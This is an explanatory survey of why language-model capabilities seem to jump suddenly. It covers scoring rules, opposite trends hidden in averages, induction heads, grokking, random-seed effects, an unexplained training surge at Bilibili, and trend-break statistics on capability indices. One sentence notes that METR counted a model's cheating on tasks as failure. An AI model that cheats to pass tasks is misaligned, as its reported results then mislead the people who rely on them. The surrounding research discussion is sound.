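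This is good evidence against the claim that scoring rules explain every emergent ability. It is weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2 and then rose gradually. Someone comparing a model whose loss is well above 2.2 with one whose loss is below it would see a jump. Du and colleagues did not rescore the word problems, so an all-or-nothing rule could still explain the flat stretch on those two benchmarks. The 2.2 threshold also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other developers' models.

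Practice for a test can remove unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions. But that unfamiliarity doesn't explain the exam results very well, because a reading-comprehension benchmark with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams were harder.

### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat average can also hide changes in different directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. On hard questions it fell first and rose later. These invented scores have the same pattern:

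| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50% | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Average | 35% | 35% | 35% | 55% |

The average stays the same from A to C, although performance on both groups of questions changes a great deal. It jumps at D because performance has started to improve again on the easy questions and is still improving on the hard ones. Wu and Lo found that the real jumps began at roughly the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve.

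One of their hard questions asks where the second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat *doesn't* flow. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to an option that would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse here than one that guesses. The researchers suggest that double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as it grows, might explain the dip on easy questions.

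Sorting questions by the small models' results may exaggerate the pattern. Some questions end up in the hard group partly because the small models happened to do badly on them, so larger models would do better on them even without a real change in trend. This effect can't explain why easy questions improve after the threshold, since it should make them look worse.

The study also used a continuous score, the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. Under this score, performance on a set of Persian questions rose smoothly instead of jumping, but performance on a general exam benchmark and BIG-bench arithmetic still rose sharply. The choice of metric therefore seems enough to explain the jump on the Persian questions, but not the other two. The arithmetic result doesn't directly contradict the smooth change in edit distance for GPT-3, because that result came from different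 models that wrote out their answers.

The large number of models also allows a check on the point about gaps between sizes. Wei and colleagues reported that models scored no better than guessing on the exam benchmark, MMLU, at about 10²² training operations, and well above it at 3 to 5 × 10²³. With 56 models, Wu and Lo put the threshold at about 3 × 10²². The two studies used different models, but the older data also had no models in much of the range between its two figures.

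### Whether anyone could have predicted the jump

A smooth measure is most useful if it predicts the jump before it happens. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged them to forecast the performance of larger models. On MMLU, this predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the overall scores did not. But they located the threshold by eye from the whole graph and chose the form of each curve to suit the pattern they had already seen. A stricter test would set the threshold and the form of each curve before anyone trained the larger models.

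Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, makes a related objection to the metric argument in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. She considers the abilities still unpredictable because the argument doesn't predict which measures will show a jump, or when. Finding a smooth measure is much easier after a jump than before one. Even with the right measure, an all-or-nothing rule magnifies small errors in a forecast. If a forecaster expects a model to get between 88% and 92% of steps right, the predicted score on ten-step tasks ranges from 28% to 43%.

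Wei, by then at OpenAI, has argued that the original reports were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic. This is true for many uses. An account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless for a bank transfer, for example. In such cases, the jump from rarely usable to usually usable answers is real for the user, even if every step improved gradually. But in translation, a nearly perfect answer is almost as useful as a perfect one, so an exact-match score would exaggerate the change.

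Wei's reply is about how useful a score is, while the metric argument is about why it rose, so both can be right. A company deciding whether to use a model should look at the all-or-nothing score, but someone who wants to know whether the developer found a new training method should also look at partial credit. Rescoring needs only the saved answers, not new runs. If partial credit rose in line with the earlier trend, the scoring rule is probably enough to explain the sudden jump. If partial credit jumped too, the cause is more likely something else, such as a leak, a new harness or a real change in the model.

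### Long tasks

Agents often take many more than ten steps, so small differences in their error rate matter more. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, a model with error rate e per step has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/e steps.

| Errors per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 34 | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 61% |
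| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps, but it nearly triples the success rate on 100-step tasks. Halving the error rate doubles the length of tasks the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

METR's time horizon is such a length, measured in hours of skilled human work. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, its chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.5^(t/h), where h is its horizon. The next table assumes that the horizon doubles with each release. It compares a benchmark of only eight-hour tasks with one that has equal numbers of tasks lasting 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours.

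| Time horizon | Eight-hour tasks only | Mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 59% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 82% |

On the eight-hour tasks, the gains are about 6, 19, 25 and 21 points, so anyone extrapolating from the first gain would see a jump in the next two releases. On the mixed benchmark, every gain is 11 or 12 points. The models improve at the same rate in both columns. A benchmark whose tasks are all about the same length is therefore especially likely to show a jump when models are improving steadily.

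The formula also shows that the length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the reliability a user needs. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure. With a constant risk of failure, Sol would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 3.6 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is very rough because it extrapolates far from the 50% level.

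Real agents don't fail at a constant rate. Some steps matter far more than others, and a wrong guess about a file's location ruined one of Bjarnason and colleagues' runs. Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If a model that makes errors on 2% of steps learns to check its work and repairs half of those errors, its score on 100-step tasks could rise from 13% to 37%, the same as if it made errors on only 1% of steps. That gain would have a single cause in the model, and the scoring rule would make it more visible.

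Compounding also makes causes harder to count. Suppose a model has a 4% error rate per step, and its developer makes two changes that each halve it. On 100-step tasks, the score rises from 1.7% to 13% with one change and to 37% with both. Whichever change comes second appears to be worth twice as much as the first, although both halve the error rate. Ablation doesn't solve this. Removing either change from the finished model would lower the score by 23 points, so the two losses add up to about 47 points, more than the total gain of 35.

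## Abrupt learning during training

A model can also learn something suddenly while its developers change nothing. The best-studied case occurs very early in training, when language models abruptly get better at using the text they have just read.

### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens in a text to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, these heads make the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

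One of their examples is the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" keeps coming back. The model reads it in pieces, including "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears again, the circuit works in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token into the token after it, so the first "leys" carries a trace of the "urs" before it.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the current "urs" with these traces and finds the match at "leys".
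3. The induction head copies "leys" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

A standard transformer needs two layers for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the first B and the second A share no information until an earlier layer has moved information between positions. The circuit also works for tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and checking which heads attend to the right position and copy from it.

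They measure in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from earlier text, by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, up from less than 1.2 times.

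Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. Such a bump is unusual because the loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that learning arithmetic, for instance, would barely change it. The window covered only 1–2% of training for the large models and did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings.

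Some predictions got worse. The passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter". When predicting "Potter" there, the models gave it a lower probability than before, because the new circuit made "Dursley" more likely. A benchmark made of such sentences would have shown a sudden decline.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Similar timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned to combine layers in general at that moment, which would allow induction heads and other useful circuits to form together. The study also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous.

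To test the link, they altered the architecture. A head recognises a token by a set of numbers called its key, and in the altered models each head could blend a token's key with that of the token before it:

new key = s × (current key) + (1 − s) × (previous key),

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This does the job of the first head in the pair, so one layer is enough. One-layer models normally never form induction heads and gain little from context. With the alteration they improved as deeper models do, and models with two or more layers improved earlier than usual.

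The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models, more than 50,000 times in total. In small models that had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each token separately, and there the result is harder to read because some of the benefit may come from heads and MLP layers working together. For full-scale models they had no such ablations. They rate their own evidence as follows:

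| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and known mechanism |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

The case for large models rests partly on their resemblance to small ones, which go through the same abrupt change by about the same amount. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German. Another head found earlier examples of the same category in a made-up sorting task, with about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Induction heads can therefore do more than copy, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning they provide. *Understanding AI from the Inside*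 (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although the core principle stays the same.

A later result suggests that copying is spread more widely across heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Bansal and colleagues removed heads one by one, starting with those that copied least. The model's total capacity for copying fell almost linearly from the first removal, so nearly every head seems to contribute. But copying is only half of what defines an induction head, and many heads copy without finding repeated patterns.

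Even in the small models, the circuit could count as one cause or two, because the induction head can't find the match without the other head's output. This dependence may partly explain why the improvement is abrupt, since half the circuit brings little benefit.

### In-context learning as a common cause

Testers often put a few solved examples before each benchmark question, and these help little if a model can't learn from context. If in-context learning improved suddenly, scores on many benchmarks could jump at once. "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?" by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, listed in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), raises this possibility in its title. If so, many separate jumps between model sizes would have a single explanation.

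One test is to score small and large models with and without solved examples. A jump that occurs only with examples would support the idea, and a jump that remains without them would count against it. The test is imperfect because the examples also show the model the answer format.

The results from Olsson and colleagues are a problem for the simplest version of this explanation. By their measure, models of very different sizes have about the same amount of in-context learning by the end of training, so the amount can't explain why only the large ones have an ability. For in-context learning to explain it, larger models would have to learn something more useful from the same context. The measure may not capture all of that difference, because a good model already predicts the 50th token well, and improving on that by a fixed amount is probably harder.

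### Grokking, a sudden result after gradual learning

In grokking, a model first gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then begins to solve the new ones after a long period without improvement. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had done this.

The model's task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. The test loss also stayed high while accuracy was low, so replacing accuracy with a continuous score would not have revealed any progress.

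The finished model turned each number into a rotation around a circle and added the rotations. To choose between possible answers c, it computed waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reach their maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would still score 0.998. The model used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the model did no better than guessing. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

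Knowing the method, they could track its growth with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it shows how well the general method works by itself. The excluded loss removes them and shows how well the model can do the training sums from memory. Together the measures divide training into three overlapping phases:

- In the first, the model memorises the training sums.
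- In the second, it gradually builds the general method, while memorised answers still spoil its results on new sums.
- In the third, weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the numbers inside the network, removes the memorised answers.

Test accuracy jumps in the third phase, after the network has learned the general method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same order of events in networks that learned other mathematical operations.

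Accuracy rose when it did because the model was losing its memorised answers. That loss raised accuracy only because the model had already spent thousands of steps building a method that worked without them. Someone who examined only the steps in which accuracy rose might miss this earlier cause. Weight decay, or a similar form of regularisation, was also necessary, since Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without it.

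These measures would have been hard to use as a warning, because calculating the restricted loss requires knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers found by analysing a finished network. Nobody has a comparable measure for a large model's knowledge of law or chemistry.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

A model's overall loss falls smoothly, which is surprising if the model learns some things abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. The paper assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a rule of grammar.

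They also suppose that some quanta are useful far more often than others and that models learn the most useful first. If the k-th most useful one helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), a model that has learned the first n has an average loss of about

L = L_min + C/n^α,

where L_min is the loss with every quantum learned and C is a constant. This is a smooth power law, although each quantum arrives all at once. With α at 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta removes 60% of the avoidable loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss follows the same kind of curve as models grow.

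To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle required the network to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd number. The first puzzle appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, in rough order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly.

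In the artificial task, a network had either solved a puzzle or not, but the losses of real language models don't fall into two such groups. The researchers followed the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one size. More often it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory if most predictions depend on several quanta. But it would also fit a theory in which models learn gradually and there are no quanta.

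The theory is still useful for thinking about benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark tests 100 equally weighted skills, and the model learns each skill abruptly at a random point in training, independently of the others. If checkpoints divide training into 20 equal intervals, the average gain is 5 points per interval, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A gain of 15 points would be more than four standard deviations above average. If the benchmark tests only five skills, each worth 20 points, about three quarters of the intervals bring no gain and the others bring 20 points or more. Abrupt learning of a single skill can therefore explain a jump on a narrow test. A jump on a broad exam would require the model to learn many skills at about the same time, which would suggest a shared cause.

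### Breakthroughs that an average conceals

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such small jumps without deciding in advance which skills to track. The simplest approach is to record the loss on each example and group the examples that improve at the same time. This fails when one example needs several skills, because its loss then falls at several points in training.

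Their method, POLCA, also splits the change in the network's parameters during training into separate directions, much as a walk across a field can be split into a northward and an eastward part. It uses directions in which the loss surface curves most strongly. For each example, POLCA estimates how much of the fall in loss came from movement along each direction, and groups the examples whose losses fell at similar times along the same direction.

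The researchers tested POLCA on a small transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the units, tens, hundreds and thousands, but not the cases in which the model had to carry a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best group. More than a third of POLCA's groups also showed a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, a period in which the ordinary loss curves showed none.

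Comparing the best groups somewhat favours POLCA, which makes a separate set of groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce a nearly pure one. But a group from one of its two leading directions contained 90% carries, so the result doesn't depend on searching dozens of directions.

In a small model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Both models were tiny by current standards. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question.

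Sorting test questions by type can reveal hidden jumps with much less effort. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed models as they learned to match verbs to subjects in phrases such as "the athlete near the bikes". At first the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are". Then they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy rose sharply where that noun matched the subject in number, and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Average accuracy across all types rose slowly. The details varied across the ten random seeds used for each model size, especially in the smaller models, but the general pattern did not come from a single run.

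### When chance decides whether a model learns

A random seed sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. Most graphs of score against model size have one training run per size, so they don't show how the scores would differ with other seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

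At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. But a graph with only one run per size could show a jump if a run failed at one size and another succeeded at the next, and with different seeds it could show steady improvement.

In an invented example, failed runs score 5% and successful ones 90%:

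| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22% |
| Medium | 50% | 48% |
| Large | 80% | 73% |

The average rises by about 25 points at each step. With one run per size, there is a 40% chance that the medium model fails and the large one succeeds, which looks like a jump of 85 points. It would then be a mistake to look for something special about the large model to explain the jump. Its greater size made success more likely, but the medium model could also have succeeded with another seed.

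The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact correctness with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted digit, so the scoring rule did not create them. Success became possible abruptly at three layers, and models with fewer layers never succeeded, whatever the seed. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so testing a single series of models would probably overestimate it.

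Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so for a more realistic test they took finished Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture. These are the results for the version with half a billion parameters:

| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Scores on MMLU |
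|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all runs close to 0% |
| 10% | Some runs close to 0%, the others at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All runs at about 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model didn't produce a valid answer. The runs differed mainly in whether they had relearned the multiple-choice format. With the 10% mixture, a model three times as large relearned it every time. All 80 runs shared most of their original training, so they show how chance affects the relearning of a format. Fully separate runs might vary more.

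Researchers can test this explanation by retraining the smaller or older model with new random seeds. If some of the new runs reach the higher score, chance variation between runs is enough to explain the jump. Only the developer could do this for a frontier model, and it would usually be too expensive.

### An unexplained surge at Bilibili

Engineers at the Chinese video company Bilibili saw a jump of this kind in a much larger training run. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.9 billion parameters trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. For the first trillion tokens, the model scored around 27% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and around 26% on MMLU, which is in English. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to about 36% and 33%. The data mixture did not change, and neither did the learning rate,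 which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

The MMLU and C-Eval scores both started close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, it knew about 1% of the MMLU answers before the surge and 11% after. On C-Eval, the share rose from about 3% to 15%. Scores on two benchmarks in different languages rose together after a long flat stretch, so chance variation in the test results is an unlikely explanation.

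Li and colleagues write that they can't yet explain the surge. They suggest that good data and a high, steady learning rate let the model reach strong results before the final phase of training. Those factors may explain why the model could do well at that stage, but not why the scores rose when they did, because the data mixture and learning rate hadn't changed over the previous trillion tokens.

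The first appearance of induction heads doesn't explain the gain either, because in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, it came at least 200 times earlier, at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A later improvement in how the model uses context could still explain it, since the engineers put five solved examples before each C-Eval and MMLU question.

The Qwen2.5 experiment suggests another possible cause of the surge, that the model learned how multiple-choice questions work. The engineers scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model that ignored the format would still have scored about 25%, and the scores did start near that level. Another of their experiments shows that a change in training can raise MMLU scores by as much as the surge did. Late in training, they continued from the same checkpoint with and without instructions and responses as 7% of the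 data. The version with this data scored 51.2% on MMLU, and the version without it scored 43.8%. Such data may teach both the format and the material, so the gain can't be attributed to the format alone.

Each of the main candidates predicts something different:

| Possible explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model learned to link answers to their letters | The score jumps when the program compares letters, but not when it compares the full text of the options |
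| It learned to use solved examples better | The score jumps with five examples, but not without any |
| It built up knowledge gradually before the scores showed it | The probability of the correct option, or a measure taken inside the network, improves before 1 trillion tokens |
| It acquired many separate skills | Scores on different exam subjects rise at different checkpoints |
| That stretch of the data contained exam questions | The gain is smaller on newly written questions, and the surge moves if those documents come later |
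| Chance decided the timing | Reruns with the same mixture but new random orders show the surge at different points, or not at all |

The first two are easy to confuse, because solved examples also show the model how to use the letters. Testing every checkpoint with letters and with full text, each with and without examples, would help separate them. The engineers already compare letters and full text on another benchmark, ARC, and have published their evaluation code. Reordering the data could also mislead, because a surge that moves could be due to either leaked questions or chance, unless it follows the same documents each time.

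Results from other kinds of benchmark would narrow the list of explanations further. Li and colleagues give figures for the surge only on C-Eval and MMLU, which share a format. They also regularly use HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and they run it without solved examples. If HellaSwag scores jumped at the same time, better use of examples could not be the whole explanation.

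Researchers might also find a new circuit that formed inside the network during the surge. That evidence would resemble the evidence on induction heads in large models and would need the same caution. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examines models that reason in internal states instead of words. Other researchers had found a pattern in those states that looked like a search through possible routes, but the same pattern appeared in a comparison model that lacked the mechanism thought to produce it. Removing the internal states from the original model hardly changed its accuracy on the search task (from 98.0% to 97.8%), although its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. The equivalent check for the Bilibili model would be to remove the new circuit and see whether both exam scores fall back towards 25%, and whether removing other parts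 of similar size has less effect.

Outsiders can't run most of these tests. Bilibili has released a checkpoint from before the final phase of training, which used the last 400 billion tokens, so the checkpoint probably dates from about 2.4 trillion tokens, long after the surge. The company could do much more if it kept a checkpoint from just before 1 trillion tokens. The whole run took about 28 days on 128 processors, so repeating the 200 billion tokens of the surge would take about two days on the same hardware. Ten repeats with different data orders would take less time than the original training.

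## Bends in the trend across model releases

When the pace of progress changes across model releases, researchers have to infer the cause from the models' release dates and scores, because nobody can rerun two years of releases by competing companies. Bilibili, by contrast, could test explanations of its surge by rerunning part of its training.

### Scores that cover several years

Most single benchmarks are useful for too short a time to show such a change. They show no progress while models fail every question, and none once models answer them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

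σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models. Two models can be placed on the same scale without being run on the same benchmark, if enough other models were run on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method, with the scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

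METR's time horizon also covers several years. Researchers usually fit a line to its logarithm, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for about 85% of the variation in that logarithm, so an acceleration in one series will usually appear in the other. That could be because both measure real ability, or because developers concentrate on the kinds of tasks both contain.

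Neither scale has natural units. On a benchmark where α is 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability. The two rises count equally because of the shape of σ. A different S-curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so a bend in the trend can depend on the choice of curve.

### Charging for the second line

The usual way to look for a trend break is to fit one straight line to the scores, then fit two lines that meet at a break date. The two lines always fit at least as well, because they can lie end to end and reproduce the single one. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges them for this extra freedom:

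BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of adjustable values in the fit, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed scores are under the best version of the fit. A lower BIC is better. One line has two adjustable values, its level and its slope. Two joined lines have four, because they add a second slope and the break date.

Epoch AI applied this to the models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. There were 17, so each adjustable value costs ln 17, or 2.83. Its published results break down as follows:

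| | Charge (k ln n) | Misfit (−2 ln L) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 5.7 | 44.7 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 11.3 | 35.7 | 47.0 |

The second line reduces the misfit by 9.0 but adds a penalty of 5.7, so the model with a break scores better by about 3.4. Raising e to half that difference gives the Bayes factor, the number by which the data should multiply the odds. Epoch AI reports a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favour of a single line would end at about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break.

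The best break date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

### Why such a result is fragile

Epoch AI repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamples of the 17 points, and the model with a break had the better BIC in about 80% of them. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

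The BIC applies the same penalty to the break date as to a slope, which is probably too small. The fitting procedure tried 5,000 dates and kept the best, so it had many chances to find a bend that arose by chance. If the date counted as two parameters instead of one, the Bayes factor would fall from 5.7 to about 1.4.

Ho and colleagues measured how often bends appear by chance. They created artificial scores for models that improved at a constant rate, then ran a program that looks for a break and raises an alarm if the second slope is steep enough compared with the first. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the program caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. On real data, the program found a break in April 2024, where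 the second slope was 1.95 times the first, just under the threshold of 2 for an alarm.

Using only record-setting models also causes problems. A model may set a record partly by luck, which is more likely when more models are released, so a busy period can look like a period of faster progress. Periods without a new record add no data points. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 points on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line had risen to 164.5. Because the line was fitted only to records, those two months did not affect it.

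Each data point in METR's series has a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. One or two extra successes, from luck or training on similar tasks, could raise a model's horizon considerably.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses expanding-window cross-validation, a test that depends less on the size of the penalty for each adjustable parameter. It fits each candidate curve to the models released up to a certain date and measures the curve's error in predicting the next six months, then adds one more model and repeats until the data run out. A curve that is too flexible tends to fit noise in the past data and so to predict badly.

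Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, and another was a line that could break once, wherever the data favoured it. A third had separate lines for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and for all other models. The other five bent upwards smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

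It tested them on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for classification tasks. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onwards, and separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single line fitted it best.

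The main conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including one that corrects for busy release periods. But several of the smooth curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. This makes the cause harder to identify, because a break suggests that something new arrived at a particular time, while a smooth curve would also fit a cause that grew slowly or many causes that accumulated. The three measures also overlap, with FrontierMath, for example, contributing to both the ECI and the mathematics index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

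Epoch AI proposed a separate trend line for reasoning models after those models had succeeded. Someone forecasting in mid-2024 wouldn't have known to draw one, so even a test on later data slightly favors the separate lines.

### What "reasoning models" includes

Epoch AI warns that its division is not clean. Within the same few months, developers began to use more computing power when a model answers (inference compute), did more reinforcement learning late in training, and released models that write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning models" therefore covers at least three changes, and a trend line can't separate their effects because they arrived together.

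Experiments on the models could separate these causes, at least partly. Switching off a reasoning model's written reasoning would also remove most of the extra computing but keep the effect of the reinforcement learning. Giving an older model as much computing as the reasoning model, used for many attempts and a majority vote, would show how much of the gain computing can produce without the new training. Neither experiment is perfect. In the first, for example, a model trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly without it.

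The "reasoning model" label also depends partly on release date. When Epoch AI updated its fit with data from 1 September 2026, it simplified by counting every model released after GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as a reasoning model. Among models released up to then, it counted only seven, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models and by 6 points a year across the 10 other record-setting models. Any other lasting change in the winter of 2024–25, such as better training data, would also make the trend line for reasoning models steeper.

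### The bend that seemed to come too early

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should have begun no earlier than September 2024. An independent analysis of METR's series found a break in February or March of that year, and used the date to test three possible causes:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, seemed too old. OpenAI's InstructGPT had used it in 2022.
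- Written reasoning seemed too new. Several models without it were already on the faster trend before o1-preview came out.
- A secret technique seemed unlikely, because one that permanently changed the pace of the whole field would probably have become known.

The analysis still leaned towards written reasoning as the least bad of the three explanations. Fitting separate lines to models with and without written reasoning, instead of looking for a date when the trend bent, also supported this explanation.

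This elimination depends on the break date being accurate. A reader objected that break dates are seldom stable, so the analyst refitted the lines many times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median break date was late April 2024 (2024.31). Half of the dates fell between late February and early May of that year, and 95% fell before the middle of May. The early limit was much less certain, with 5% of the dates falling at the start of 2023 or earlier.

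At first sight that rules out o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September. But fits that share most of their data agree with each other more than fits to fresh data would. For a well-behaved statistic, leaving out a fifth of the data shows only about half of the real uncertainty, and break dates are less well behaved than most. Different fits to METR's series also disagree:

| Series and method | Break | Increase in pace |
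|---|---|---|
| ECI, two joined lines (Epoch AI) | April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| Ho and colleagues' capability scores, two joined lines | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| METR time horizon, independent analysis | Median of late April 2024 | Not given here |
| METR time horizon (Epoch AI) | October 2024 | 1.4 times |

Epoch AI dates the bend in METR's series to just after o1-preview, so that fit doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. Doubling times also suggest a later change. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put METR's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Most of the shortening came in 2025, when reasoning models held the records.

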